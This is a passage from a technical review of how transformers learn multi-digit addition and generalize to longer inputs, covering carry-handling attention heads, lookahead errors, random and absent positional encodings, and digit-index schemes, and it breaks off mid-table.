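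Difficult carries don't seem to be a serious problem at trained lengths. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes models trained on reversed sums of two, three or four numbers with up to three digits. The models were generally accurate even when every column produced the largest possible carry, as in 999+999, though accuracy fell with more addends.

### Priming with a few longer sums

To test length generalization, Kruthoff trained new models on three-digit sums padded to six places, so that 128+367 became 000128+000367. Padding keeps matching digits seven places apart in both training and testing. The models still reached only 10–15% accuracy on six-digit sums. One model that Kruthoff examined closely scored about 20% halfway through training and 2% at the end.

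Halfway through training, this model's attention maps linked matching digits in all six columns. Later, some of these links disappeared in the three columns that had contained only zeros. The declines in attention and accuracy are again only correlated. With RoPE, a purely positional rule should apply in every column, so the heads probably relied on content too. For instance, they may have learned to treat padding zeros differently from other digits.

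Jelassi and colleagues had found that a few long examples in the training data can prevent such failures, a method they call priming. They introduced it for multiplication. With 50 long examples in a training set of 5,000, models otherwise trained on five-digit by three-digit products could multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones. When Kruthoff added 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 three-digit sums, accuracy on six-digit addition rose to 93%, and the attention maps now linked matching digits in all six columns.

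Priming adds examples of the target length to the training data, so it isn't length generalization in the strict sense. But 100 examples are presumably too few to teach six-digit addition from scratch, and Kruthoff suspects that they help the model extend the circuit it already learned for three digits. A fine-tuning result is consistent with this. When Kruthoff took the unprimed model from halfway through training and briefly fine-tuned it on 500 six-digit sums, it reached 94% on six digits and 97% on three.

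The evidence that the circuit stays the same is weaker. The overall size of the fine-tuned model's weights changed by only 0.2%, but individual weights can change a lot without changing the overall size. In the primed model, removing the final MLP mostly harmed accuracy on sums without carries, the opposite of its effect in the three-digit models. A first-layer head had also become important for carrying in the three new columns. These ablations suggest that priming rearranges part of the circuit.

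Priming was also much less effective in decoder-only models, the type used for most language models. With 500 six-digit examples, accuracy on six digits reached only 59%, and accuracy on three digits fell.

### Failure in stages

The models that failed on padded sums had never seen nonzero digits in the upper columns, so the test introduced more than one change. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tried to separate such changes, using tiny decoders with either one layer and vectors of length 16 or two layers and vectors of length 32. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The basic training set contains all 10,000 two-digit sums, written in ordinary order with padding, as in 49+07=056. It covers all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so a model that fails on three-digit sums can't be missing a rule for a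 single column.

The first test keeps the same sums but writes them in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056, which changes the offsets from 3 and 6 to 4 and 8. A model with APE scored 92.0% in the two-digit layout and 0.08% in the three-digit layout. Training on both layouts raised the three-digit score to 44.3%. Models with other position schemes, including a simplified form of coupled IDs, stayed at or near zero.

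Some of these models learned the original task poorly, which limits the comparison of position schemes. The model with no position information got only 9.4% of two-digit sums right. For APE, the new layout also introduces untrained position IDs, so the test can't separate their effect from that of the change in offset.

The second stage concerns the meaning of the hundreds digit. In answers to two-digit sums, this digit is 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 otherwise. Shintani found that models still treated it as a carry flag in three-digit sums, scoring the 0 or 1 indicated by the carry much higher than the correct digit. Targeted training data reversed this preference, but the same amount of repeated data did not.

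Once the upper digits had improved, the models often attached the wrong lower digits to them. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most. Among the larger models' remaining errors with the top two digits correct, 95–97% involved only the tens digit, and a fourth set of examples reduced these. The repairs had the following effects on exact-match accuracy:

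| Repair | Test | Control | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layouts in training | Two-digit sums in a three-digit layout | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Examples aimed at the carry flag | Three-digit sums with a four-digit answer | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Lower digits taught with the upper ones | Three-digit sums with a four-digit answer | 39.0% | 58.5% |
| Examples aimed at the tens digit | Three-digit sums with a four-digit answer | 66.4% | 82.2% |

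The last three controls received the same amount of extra training data, so these comparisons are causal evidence that the content of the data mattered, but they don't show which heads were responsible. The carry-flag interpretation is based on output scores and summaries of attention, and Shintani states that it lacks a full circuit proof.

The rows are also separate experiments. The third row starts at 39.0%, far above the 2.5% at the end of the second, and the paper doesn't isolate the cause of this rise. The last row uses the larger model.

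The later stages nevertheless suggest that not all addition failures are failures to find the right digits. A model can attend correctly and still have learned to treat the hundreds digit only as a flag. Some of these problems may be specific to ordinary digit order, in which the model must write the hundreds before working out the units, but Shintani didn't test the reversed format.

### Transfer from related tasks

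Priming and Shintani's repairs use longer sums or data chosen to correct a particular error. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, instead used other tasks to teach models to add longer numbers. They trained six-layer RoPE models on reversed addition with up to 16 digits and on two related tasks with up to 32 digits, adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, while the best jointly trained models generalized towards 32. Training with 32-digit subtraction had a similar effect. Addition accuracy remained low beyond 32 digits.

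When the additional task was to copy the first number from a sum of up to 32 digits, addition did not improve beyond 16 digits, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough. These comparisons are causal evidence that the choice of additional task matters.

The growing offsets suggest an explanation. Cai and colleagues reverse all the numbers, so adding without carries requires a model to look $n$ and $2n+1$ places back, as ordinary addition does. Adding without carries therefore trains both lookups for up to 32 digits, while copying the first number trains only one. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for all their results, since marking the carries also requires both digits but helped less on its own than adding without carries.

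The transfer was unreliable. Five training runs that differed only in their initial weights gave very different results, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits fluctuated considerably during a single run. Transfer was also weaker with NoPE than with RoPE in most of the tasks tested.

Cai and colleagues then asked whether the tasks transfer because they share attention heads. At several points during training, they replaced the output of each of the 36 heads with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task, which gave a map of the important heads for each task. As the maps for addition and subtraction became more alike, the gap between the two tasks' accuracies on long inputs shrank. The attention weights showed the same trend. For addition and copying, neither measure tracked the gap.

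Each ablation is causal evidence that a task depends on a head, but the link between shared heads and transfer is only correlational, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Both could result from the model getting better at long additions, since a model that solves two similar tasks may use similar heads. To show that sharing causes the transfer, an experiment would have to prevent the tasks from using the same heads and check whether addition still extends to longer numbers.

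## Addition in pretrained language models

The small transformers above learned little besides arithmetic and had at most a few dozen heads. Mistral-7B, an open language model, has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and learned addition along with everything else in its training text. It reads each digit as one token, while some other models group up to three digits into a token. Pretrained models also normally write answers with the leading digit first.

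### Heads that bring in a carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for the heads that handle carries in Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, which all read numbers one digit at a time. They sorted sums by how far a carry travels. In 44+28, the units carry into the tens and the carry stops there, so the chain has length 1. In 35556+24447, the units produce a carry and three columns that each add up to 9 pass it along, so the chain has length 4 and the answer is 60003. Changing the final 7 to a 2 removes the carry and makes the answer 59998.

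They used activation patching on such pairs to find the responsible heads. They took a head's value vector for a digit in the column where the carry starts, copied it into the run without a carry, and measured how much more likely the higher leading digit became. For chains of length 1, the strongest head in Mistral-7B raised this probability by 52 percentage points. For chains of length 2, the strongest heads were different and raised it by only 2 points. The largest effects were in layers 15 to 20.

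The attention maps fit this result. Before Mistral-7B writes a digit, the two strongest heads for chains of length 1 attend to both digits in the next column to the right, and they move one column along with each new digit. The offsets therefore grow, as in the small models. For longer chains, the strongest heads spread their attention unevenly over many digits. Number length mattered much less than chain length. When digits were added on both sides to make the numbers 6 to 11 digits long, the same heads remained strongest, with almost the same effects.

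Wang and colleagues then changed the attention that the two strongest heads for each chain length gave to the column where the carry starts. They either set it to zero or added 0.6 to it. Mistral-7B's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Chain length | Unchanged | Attention set to zero | Same change in random heads | Attention increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 34.8 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
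| 6 | 20.3 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 19.2 |

In Gemma-7B, setting the heads' attention to zero lowered accuracy on carry chains of length 1 from 99.3% to 1.5%. Nearly all the changed answers matched the result of adding the columns without the carry. This is strong causal evidence that these heads supply the carry in short chains. On longer chains, the heads contributed little even before the intervention, and making them attend to the correct column fixed only some of the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the value vectors also lose information about the carry.

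### Changing attention during a whole sum

The main experiment applied these changes to random sums without retraining the model. Before each digit of the answer, a program worked out from the two numbers whether a carry would arrive and where it would start. If there was no carry, the program set the length-1 heads' attention to the next column to zero. If there was one, it increased attention to the column where the carry started, using the two heads identified for that chain length. Mistral-7B's exact-match accuracy rose at every length:

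| Digits per number | Unchanged | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| 60 | 0% | 0.2% |

Gemma-7B improved much less on 20-digit sums, from 0.08% to 4.3%.

The intervention changed only the attention of selected heads, so the gain shows that how these heads handle carries contributes to the failure. It doesn't show that Mistral-7B could reach 38% by itself, because the program solved the hard part of each carry and passed on the result through the attention weights. It also doesn't show that position encoding is the sole cause. Wang and colleagues left RoPE unchanged, and 62% of the 20-digit answers were still wrong.

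They also classified the unmodified model's errors. Missed carries were the most common error in short sums, but the vast majority of errors in longer sums came from misalignment, where the model added digits from different columns. They cite earlier work linking misalignment to position encoding but did not test the link.

This classification is hard to reconcile with the size of the gain, because an intervention aimed only at carries corrected over a third of the wrong 20-digit answers. Either carries caused more of the errors than the classification indicates, or directing heads to the correct column also reduced misalignment. Wang and colleagues don't report which kinds of error the intervention fixed.

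### Fine-tuning on longer chains

Training can produce a better mechanism. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on a mixture of sums with carry chains, similar sums in which no carry arrives, and random numbers of up to 80 digits. For chains of length 1 or 2, the model kept its old method of attending to nearby columns. For longer chains it developed a new one that involves two kinds of head:

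- A detection head acts while the model is still reading the second number. It brings information about each digit of the first number to the matching digit of the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that this lets the model determine whether the column adds up to more than 9.
- A target head acts when the model writes the answer, and attends directly to the digit where the carry starts.

In a model trained on chains of length up to 10, ablating the detection head lowered accuracy on chains of length 4 from 99.7% to 55.4%. Ablating the target head lowered it to 51.6%, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. Ablating either the detection head or the target head left accuracy on chains of length 1 and 2 at 100%. Without the detection head, the target head's attention also became disordered, which is causal evidence that the target head depends on the detection head. A fine-tuned Llama2-7B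 developed a similar pair of heads.

The new mechanism did not generalize to longer chains. The model scored 91.7% on chains of length 10, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond the trained maximum, and at length 12 no head had a sizeable effect on the carry. Untrained position values probably don't explain the failure, because the training data included much longer numbers. However, the target head had to look more columns to the right than it had in training. This resembles the growing-offset problem, although the required distance depends on the digits as well as the length of the numbers.

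### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give a simpler explanation for carry errors. They propose that a model writing one digit of the answer considers only the column for that digit and the next one to the right. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column, and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could enter that column, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The carry out of the next column is then one of two values:

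$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are the same, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model has to guess.

In 147+255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. The carry into the hundreds is $\lfloor 9/10\rfloor=0$ without a carry from the units and $\lfloor 10/10\rfloor=1$ with one, so the answer starts with 3 or 4. The units add up to 12, which carries 1 into the tens and makes the answer 402. But the units are two columns away from the hundreds, and a model that predicts no carry into the hundreds writes 3 as the first digit.

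This model has matched the right digits, pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. A misaligned model might instead add the 1 from 147 to the middle 5 of 255. The two failures also need different remedies. Reversed format makes lookahead unnecessary, but the model still has to match the digits. A better position encoding could help a model match digits without helping it look further ahead.

To test the explanation, Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the vectors from which models predict the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. A patching experiment on Gemma-2-9B gives causal evidence that the tens digits do affect the hundreds digit. The researchers took the activity of MLP neurons associated with the tens digit in a sum with a carry, such as 347+482, and copied it into a sum without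 one, such as 347+231. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

The accuracy figures suggest that models sometimes look more than one digit ahead, and neither experiment shows otherwise. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model that ignored the units would average 50% on the leading digit across sums with and without a carry, whichever way it tended to guess. Gemma-2-2B averaged about 72%, Mistral-7B 74% and Gemma-2-9B 87%. One-digit lookahead is therefore a good guide to which sums are difficult, but it does not describe exactly what the models do.

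Lookahead becomes a bigger problem as the number of addends grows, because more column sums leave the carry uncertain. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the units can carry up to 3, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3. The hundreds digits add up to 6, which makes the leading digit 8 or 9 (the answer is 901). Baeumel and colleagues predicted leading-digit accuracy of 97% for two addends, 88% for four and 54% for eleven. The models' accuracy followed this decline closely, though it fell below the prediction for eight to ten addends.

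Larger tokens only shift the limit. Llama-3 writes three digits per token, so it has to work out the carries within each token together. In six-digit sums, it still had trouble when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds into the thousands. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit right in 48% of these sums, compared with 67% when the carry came directly from the hundreds.

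These tests used only three- or six-digit numbers, but the heuristic also implies an accuracy for longer sums. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and half the resulting guesses are wrong, so each column that can pass on an uncertain carry has a 5% chance of causing an error. A 20-digit sum has 19 such columns, which gives an accuracy of $0.95^{19}\approx 38\%$. (This matches the score after Wang and colleagues' intervention only by coincidence.) Unmodified Mistral-7B scored only 3%, so limited lookahead can't explain most of its failures at this length, and misalignment could account for many of them.

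### Longer sums in work from 2026

In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers found both kinds of error in much larger models. They asked the models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and give only the answer. They classified an error as misalignment if the answer's first six digits matched those of the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. They classified it as a close carry error if the first wrong digit was off by one and the column to its right added up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. With two addends, every mistake that one-digit lookahead produces is a close carry error.

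Together, the two groups accounted for 87.9% of the errors made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures may not describe current ones.

Misalignment also varied with how the models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude's misaligned answers were most often shifted by three digits, while those of Gemini, which appears to read single digits, were typically shifted by one. In both cases the shift is one token. This suggests that the models misalign whole tokens rather than individual digits, but the evidence comes only from their answers and doesn't show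 which attention heads are involved. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation, similar to attention dilution, in which models give some attention to irrelevant tokens and the resulting errors accumulate over long inputs.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked inside Qwen3-4B as it added three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity

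$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots,$$

where $r_1$ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ that of the one after it, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 147+255, $\Phi=0.9+0.12=1.02$, so a slight underestimate loses the carry. As this predicts, errors were concentrated where $\Phi$ was near a whole number, and the fitted noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05.

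A model would make roughly the same error if it read the next column exactly and assumed average digits beyond it, so the noise figure for three addends fits both this account and one-digit lookahead. With five addends, the fitted noise was 0.25, about four times what one-digit lookahead would produce.

Carries were a bigger obstacle here than finding the digits. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, then calculated each answer digit from them. This gave 86.7% of digits correct. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing its column sum with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%.

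They also changed Qwen's answers by pushing its last-layer vectors from one answer digit towards the next. This is weak causal evidence about carrying, because pushing the vectors towards those for 5 should make an answer of 5 more likely however the model calculates carries.

Other causal studies from 2026 use shorter sums. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) patches vectors between prompts whose answers fit in one token. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo-3-7B on sums of up to six digits. Probes could read the carries, but in 64 pairs of sums, activation patching never produced the answer expected from a changed carry. A method that learns which part of a vector to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases.

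Dalton required every other digit to stay the same, a stricter test than the shift in probability that Wang and colleagues measured. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model uses a carry just because the carry is readable. None of these 2026 studies changes the attention of individual heads during long addition, so Wang and colleagues' intervention remains the most direct evidence of its role.

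### Written working and tools

All of these experiments except Dalton's required direct answers. A model that writes out its working can start with the units and record each carry, so it doesn't need to look ahead. Dalton compared direct answers with written working on problems that Olmo completed both ways. After the last stage of training, written working raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The gains at two earlier stages were not statistically significant. The final model often failed to finish the longer working for six-digit sums.

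A model can avoid the problem by using a calculator or a short program. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only model whose accuracy stayed close to 100% on long numbers. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

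## Random positions and no positions

Researchers have tried two ways to address untrained position values without changing the task format. One is to give short training inputs the position IDs of much longer ones. The other is to remove the explicit position encoding, so that there are no position values to leave untrained.

### Drawing and sorting random IDs

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, number the tokens of a short input as if they were scattered through a long one. For each training batch, their method works as follows:

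1. Draw an input length $n$ between 1 and the longest training length.
2. Draw $n$ different whole numbers from 1 to $L$, where $L$ is larger than the longest test input.
3. Sort the numbers in ascending order.
4. Give the smallest number to the first token as its position ID, the next to the second token, and so on.

Suppose $L$ is 20 and the input is f k b r m. If the draw is 17, 3, 10, 20, 9, sorting gives 3, 9, 10, 17, 20, which become the IDs of f, k, b, r and m in that order. Longer test inputs get their IDs in the same way, so an input of twelve tokens would use twelve of the same 20 numbers, all of which have occurred in training.

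The IDs preserve the order of the tokens, because a later token always has a higher ID, but not the exact distance between them. For example, b and r are neighbours and f and b are two places apart, yet the IDs in each pair differ by 7. A head can still find the previous token by attending to the nearest lower ID, but no fixed difference between IDs means "two places back". The model could recover exact positions by counting (b is third because two tokens have lower IDs), but counting is hard on long inputs.

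With a random start, the IDs stay consecutive, so two IDs further apart than the length of the longest training input never occur together in training. Random IDs can be that far apart, so they can also train RoPE on these larger distances.

With random positions, each ID in a long input has occurred in training, but never alongside so many others. The average gap between neighbouring IDs in an input of $n$ tokens is $(L+1)/(n+1)$. With $L=2048$, it falls from 50 at 40 tokens to about 4 at 500.

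### Results on fifteen tasks

Ruoss and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, with $L=2048$. The 15 tasks included reversing a string, sorting and binary arithmetic. The models were five-layer encoders, which have no causal mask. They produced the whole answer at once, in blank tokens at the end of the input.

The comparison covered five encodings (sinusoidal, APE, RoPE, ALiBi and a relative encoding that computes part of each attention score from distance), each with ordinary and with random IDs, plus a model with no encoding. The table gives the best accuracy of each kind, in percent, averaged over the test lengths:

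| Task | Guessing | Best without random IDs | Best with random IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Duplicate | 50 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | 50 | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate String | 50 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Binary Addition | 50 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Bucket Sort | 20 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Modular Arithmetic | 20 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Parity Check | 50 | 51.9 | 52.6 |

In Missing Duplicate, the input is a string written twice with one token hidden, and the model has to fill in that token. This task had the largest gain, 43.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 12.0 points over all 15 tasks. Sorting the IDs was essential, since the sinusoidal version lost 15.7 points on average without it.

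These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they measure correct tokens rather than fully correct answers, and each is the best of 30 training runs. On Reverse String, the average over ten runs was 77.1%, not far above the 73.1% for Duplicate String.

Random position IDs hardly helped with parity, binary multiplication or square roots, where accuracy stayed within four percentage points of guessing. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the digits, so position values can't be the main obstacle in that task.

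The method also saves computation because the model can train on shorter inputs, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the input length. On Missing Duplicate, Ruoss and colleagues compared a model with random IDs, trained on up to 40 tokens, with an ordinary relative model trained on up to 500. The model with random IDs completed 168.4 training steps per second, compared with 22.1 for the other. It passed 90% accuracy on lengths 41 to 500 about 35 times sooner. Since its steps were only 7.6 times faster, it must also have needed fewer of them.

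On Reverse String, the attention maps of both the ordinary and the randomized relative model had an X-shaped pattern at length 40, with one arm linking each output to its mirrored input. At length 150, only the model with random IDs still had this pattern. Its accuracy on a sample of 30 strings of that length was 99.4%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. The maps are correlational, but the difference in accuracy is causal evidence that the choice of IDs matters, because the models otherwise used the same encoding and training lengths.

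### Random Float Sampling

Someone using random IDs has to choose $L$ before training, and the longest input can't exceed it. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove this limit by using fractions instead of whole numbers. In training, they draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each token, sort the numbers, and multiply them by 1,000. At test time they space the positions evenly. Token $i$ in an input of $n$ tokens gets

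$$1000\cdot\frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{train}},\,n)},$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the training length. If that length is 5, a five-token input has positions 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900, and a ten-token input has 50, 150, 250 and so on up to 950. An input of any length fits below 1,000. The maximum in the denominator keeps very short inputs from being spread out more widely than in training.

Shimizu and colleagues tested Random Float Sampling on decoders with about 100 million parameters, measuring exact-match accuracy. One task was to copy lists of up to 20 words in training and up to 40 in testing. With sinusoidal encoding, the method kept accuracy at roughly 80% at twice the trained length, while NoPE had dropped to about 20% at 1.5 times the trained length. With RoPE, the method averaged 83.7% over the unseen lengths. With either encoding, it did at least as well as NoPE across the tasks.

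ALiBi also improved on every task, but by less. It still did worse than NoPE on reversal, addition, copying a single repeated word, and SCAN, in which the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. ALiBi had less to gain because it never rotates queries and keys by unfamiliar angles or adds unfamiliar vectors to the embeddings.

In a further test on copying with RoPE, Shimizu and colleagues drew the training positions from a bell-shaped distribution but kept the even spacing at test time. Accuracy on unseen lengths fell from 83.7% to 0%. Spacing the test positions to match the bell shape brought it back to 81.9%. This is strong causal evidence that a mismatch between training and test position values can by itself make a model fail on unseen lengths.

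The comparison with whole-number IDs is less clear. Models using the method of Ruoss and colleagues often did poorly even at trained lengths, but they trained for only 40,000 steps, compared with 2 million in the original work. Random fractions and random whole numbers are also similar when an input has only 20 words, so part of the advantage may come from even spacing at test time, which the comparison doesn't test separately.

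The evidence from ordinary language is weak. Shimizu and colleagues trained small language models on web text and tested them on seven sets of commonsense questions. On questions longer than the training inputs, Random Float Sampling raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. Nearly half of the gain came from WinoGrande, where the score rose from 46.2% to 50.2%. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Shimizu and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy on the length tests still falls as inputs get longer.

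### The case for no positional encoding

In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with four encodings on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. They trained decoders of about 107 million parameters from scratch, on lengths up to 20 for most tasks, and tested them on lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models were almost perfect at trained lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by the T5 bias, then ALiBi, with RoPE and sinusoidal encoding last.

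A decoder without position encodings can infer a token's position from the token's attention weight on a start marker. The causal mask hides later tokens, so this weight is $1/t$ at the $t$-th position if attention is even. Once an MLP has turned the weight into $t$, later heads can compare positions. If a query contains the pair $(-i, 1)$ and a key the pair $(1, j)$, their dot product is $j-i$, a penalty that grows linearly with distance like ALiBi's. Even an untrained decoder has some position information, since its internal vectors vary less at later positions, which *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* cites a proof of.

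But this signal fades at later positions, as it does with large counts. Neighbouring weights differ by $1/(t(t-1))$, which is about 0.000001 at the thousandth position. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that telling neighbours apart therefore requires rapidly growing parameters. An induction head has to attend to the previous token at some stage, and in their experiments NoPE did poorly on a task that requires an induction head. It generalized well on tasks for which they had found a solution without position information.

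Huang and colleagues also explain why their results favour APE over NoPE, while those of Kazemnejad and colleagues favoured NoPE. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues used sinusoidal vectors and never trained the model on the later ones, which put that encoding at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues used learned vectors and started from random positions, so that training covered all the vectors. The choice of copying tasks also mattered. NoPE did well on two variants that only required the right number of tokens. In the third, the model had to reproduce the tokens themselves, and neither NoPE nor sinusoidal encoding generalized to twice the trained length.

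The 2023 ranking therefore shows that NoPE often beat encodings whose later position values had not been trained, but not that using no encoding is best. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences are. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* calls NoPE's generalization in that study "extremely weak", though slightly better than that of the explicit encodings.

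After submitting the paper, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with about a billion parameters on code, using sequences of 1,024 tokens. The RoPE model's predictions broke down on longer sequences. NoPE and ALiBi generalized about equally well to almost twice the training length, and beyond that ALiBi was more stable.

### New distances in inputs of familiar length

Longer inputs usually bring both new positions and new offsets. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separate the two by keeping every input at 256 tokens. In their main task, the model sees ten tokens, a marker, some random tokens and a second marker, and then has to repeat the ten tokens. The two markers were 15 to 25 places apart in training and up to 120 apart in testing.

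Every position and distance in the test inputs also appeared in the training inputs. Only the required offset is new, so this is not length generalization in the strict sense. All three kinds of model were accurate at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, both in this task and in one where the model had to repeat only the even numbers. Untrained rotations can't explain RoPE's failure, because training covered every angle used in the test.

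The markers may explain why NoPE did well. A head could find the first marker by its content at any delay, and the tokens to copy are always just before it. Distance does not affect this search under NoPE, but under RoPE it changes the scores, as it did when Jerad and colleagues tested searches for distant symbols. This explanation is an inference, because Nevermann and Gros did not examine the attention weights. The fixed length also helps NoPE, because it keeps the weights on early tokens within their trained range.

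NoPE needs a fairly large model. In models with narrower vectors, it had trouble learning even the trained delays, while RoPE and ALiBi were more reliable. The main results come from the best of five runs and were measured with all previous tokens correct, so one mistake can't cause others.

Nevermann and Gros widened the range of trained delays from 0–5 to 0–50 in several steps. Accuracy at delays beyond the range improved, but less than in proportion to the range's width. Training on more varied delays thus helped the models generalize, but did not teach them a rule that works for every delay.

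### Finding the corresponding token

Random IDs and random starts ensure that a model has trained on the position values used at test time. In copying and addition, a head must also locate the earlier token that corresponds to the next output token. Huang and colleagues separated these requirements with two copying tasks. They trained APE models with a random start on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. The models could copy strings in which every token was different, but not strings with repeated tokens.

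Copying a string with repeated tokens involves the same growing offset as copying one without, and in both cases training had covered every position vector. The tasks differ in that an induction head can copy a string without repeats. To copy `c a d b`, a model that has just written `a` can search for the earlier `a` and write the token after it, `d`. This requires only the fixed offset between neighbouring tokens. In `a c a d`, the same search finds two `a` tokens, one followed by `c` and the other by `d`, and the model needs position to choose between them.

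One typical error that Shimizu and colleagues list looks like this problem. A RoPE model with Random Float Sampling was copying a line containing J B J F and wrote J F J F. After the first J, it wrote the token that follows the second J. A single example can't establish the mechanism, but the model copied the rest of the line correctly, so unfamiliar position values are an unlikely cause.

In the copying experiments of Huang and colleagues, unfamiliar pairs of positions could also have caused the failure, because a random start trains every vector but never places IDs that are very far apart in the same training input. Duplicate String helps to rule this out, because Ruoss and colleagues drew IDs from the whole range for every input. Their models also produced all the output tokens at once, so they had no previous output token to search for and had to match tokens by position. The best model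 still got only 75.1% of the bits right, about the score expected from predicting half of them correctly and guessing the rest.

Reverse String and Missing Duplicate are exceptions. In both tasks the distance to the corresponding token grows with length, yet the best models scored 95.1% and 100%. The order of the IDs is enough in principle to solve these tasks, for example by counting the tokens on each side, so a model can still learn to find the corresponding token when IDs are random. Whether training succeeds varies with the task and the run.

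Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why copying is hard. They study transformers that can use position in only two ways. Their position vectors may repeat with a fixed period, and their heads may treat tokens at particular short distances differently from the rest. They prove that if a single such transformer solves a task at every length, an idealized training procedure will generalize to inputs twice as long as those in training, once the training inputs are long enough. The procedure always chooses a model that fits all the shorter inputs and is close to the simplest that does.

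They then prove that no transformer of this kind can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. Suppose the string to be copied has $N$ bits. With position so restricted, all the information that later tokens can get from the string fits into a message of $C\log_2 N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the model but not on $N$. There are $2^{C\log_2 N}=N^C$ possible messages but $2^N$ possible strings. If $C$ were 10 and $N$ were 100, there would be $10^{20}$ messages for about $10^{30}$ strings, so many different strings would produce the same message and the model couldn't copy them all.

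The proof shows that under the idealized procedure, some measure of the model's complexity, such as its depth, precision or the size of its weights, has to keep growing with the input. This doesn't mean that every trained transformer must fail at twice its trained length. The proof applies only to APE and NoPE, though it fits the wider pattern in which copying works when content identifies the right token.

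Addition resembles copying repeated tokens because the same ten digits recur throughout both numbers, and a digit's value doesn't reveal its column. On Binary Addition, random IDs raised the best score only from 54.3% to 64.5%. That result alone doesn't show whether the difficulty lies in matching digits or in carrying, but we would expect this failure if the model had trained on every ID and still couldn't tell which digits belonged together.

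## Digit-index hints and Abacus embeddings

Index hints and Abacus embeddings directly mark which digits belong to the same column, which random position IDs don't do. Index hints are extra tokens in the text, one beside each digit, that identify the digit's column. Abacus embeddings leave the text unchanged and add a trained vector for the column to each digit's embedding.

### One sum in both formats

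Take 128+367=495, which in reversed format is 821+763=594. If a stands for the units, b for the tens and c for the hundreds, index hints turn it into:

a8b2c1+a7b6c3=a5b9c4

Abacus embeddings instead number the digits within each number. The count restarts at every new number, and the plus and equals signs get 0:

| Token | 8 | 2 | 1 | + | 7 | 6 | 3 | = | 5 | 9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
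| Ordinary position ID | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
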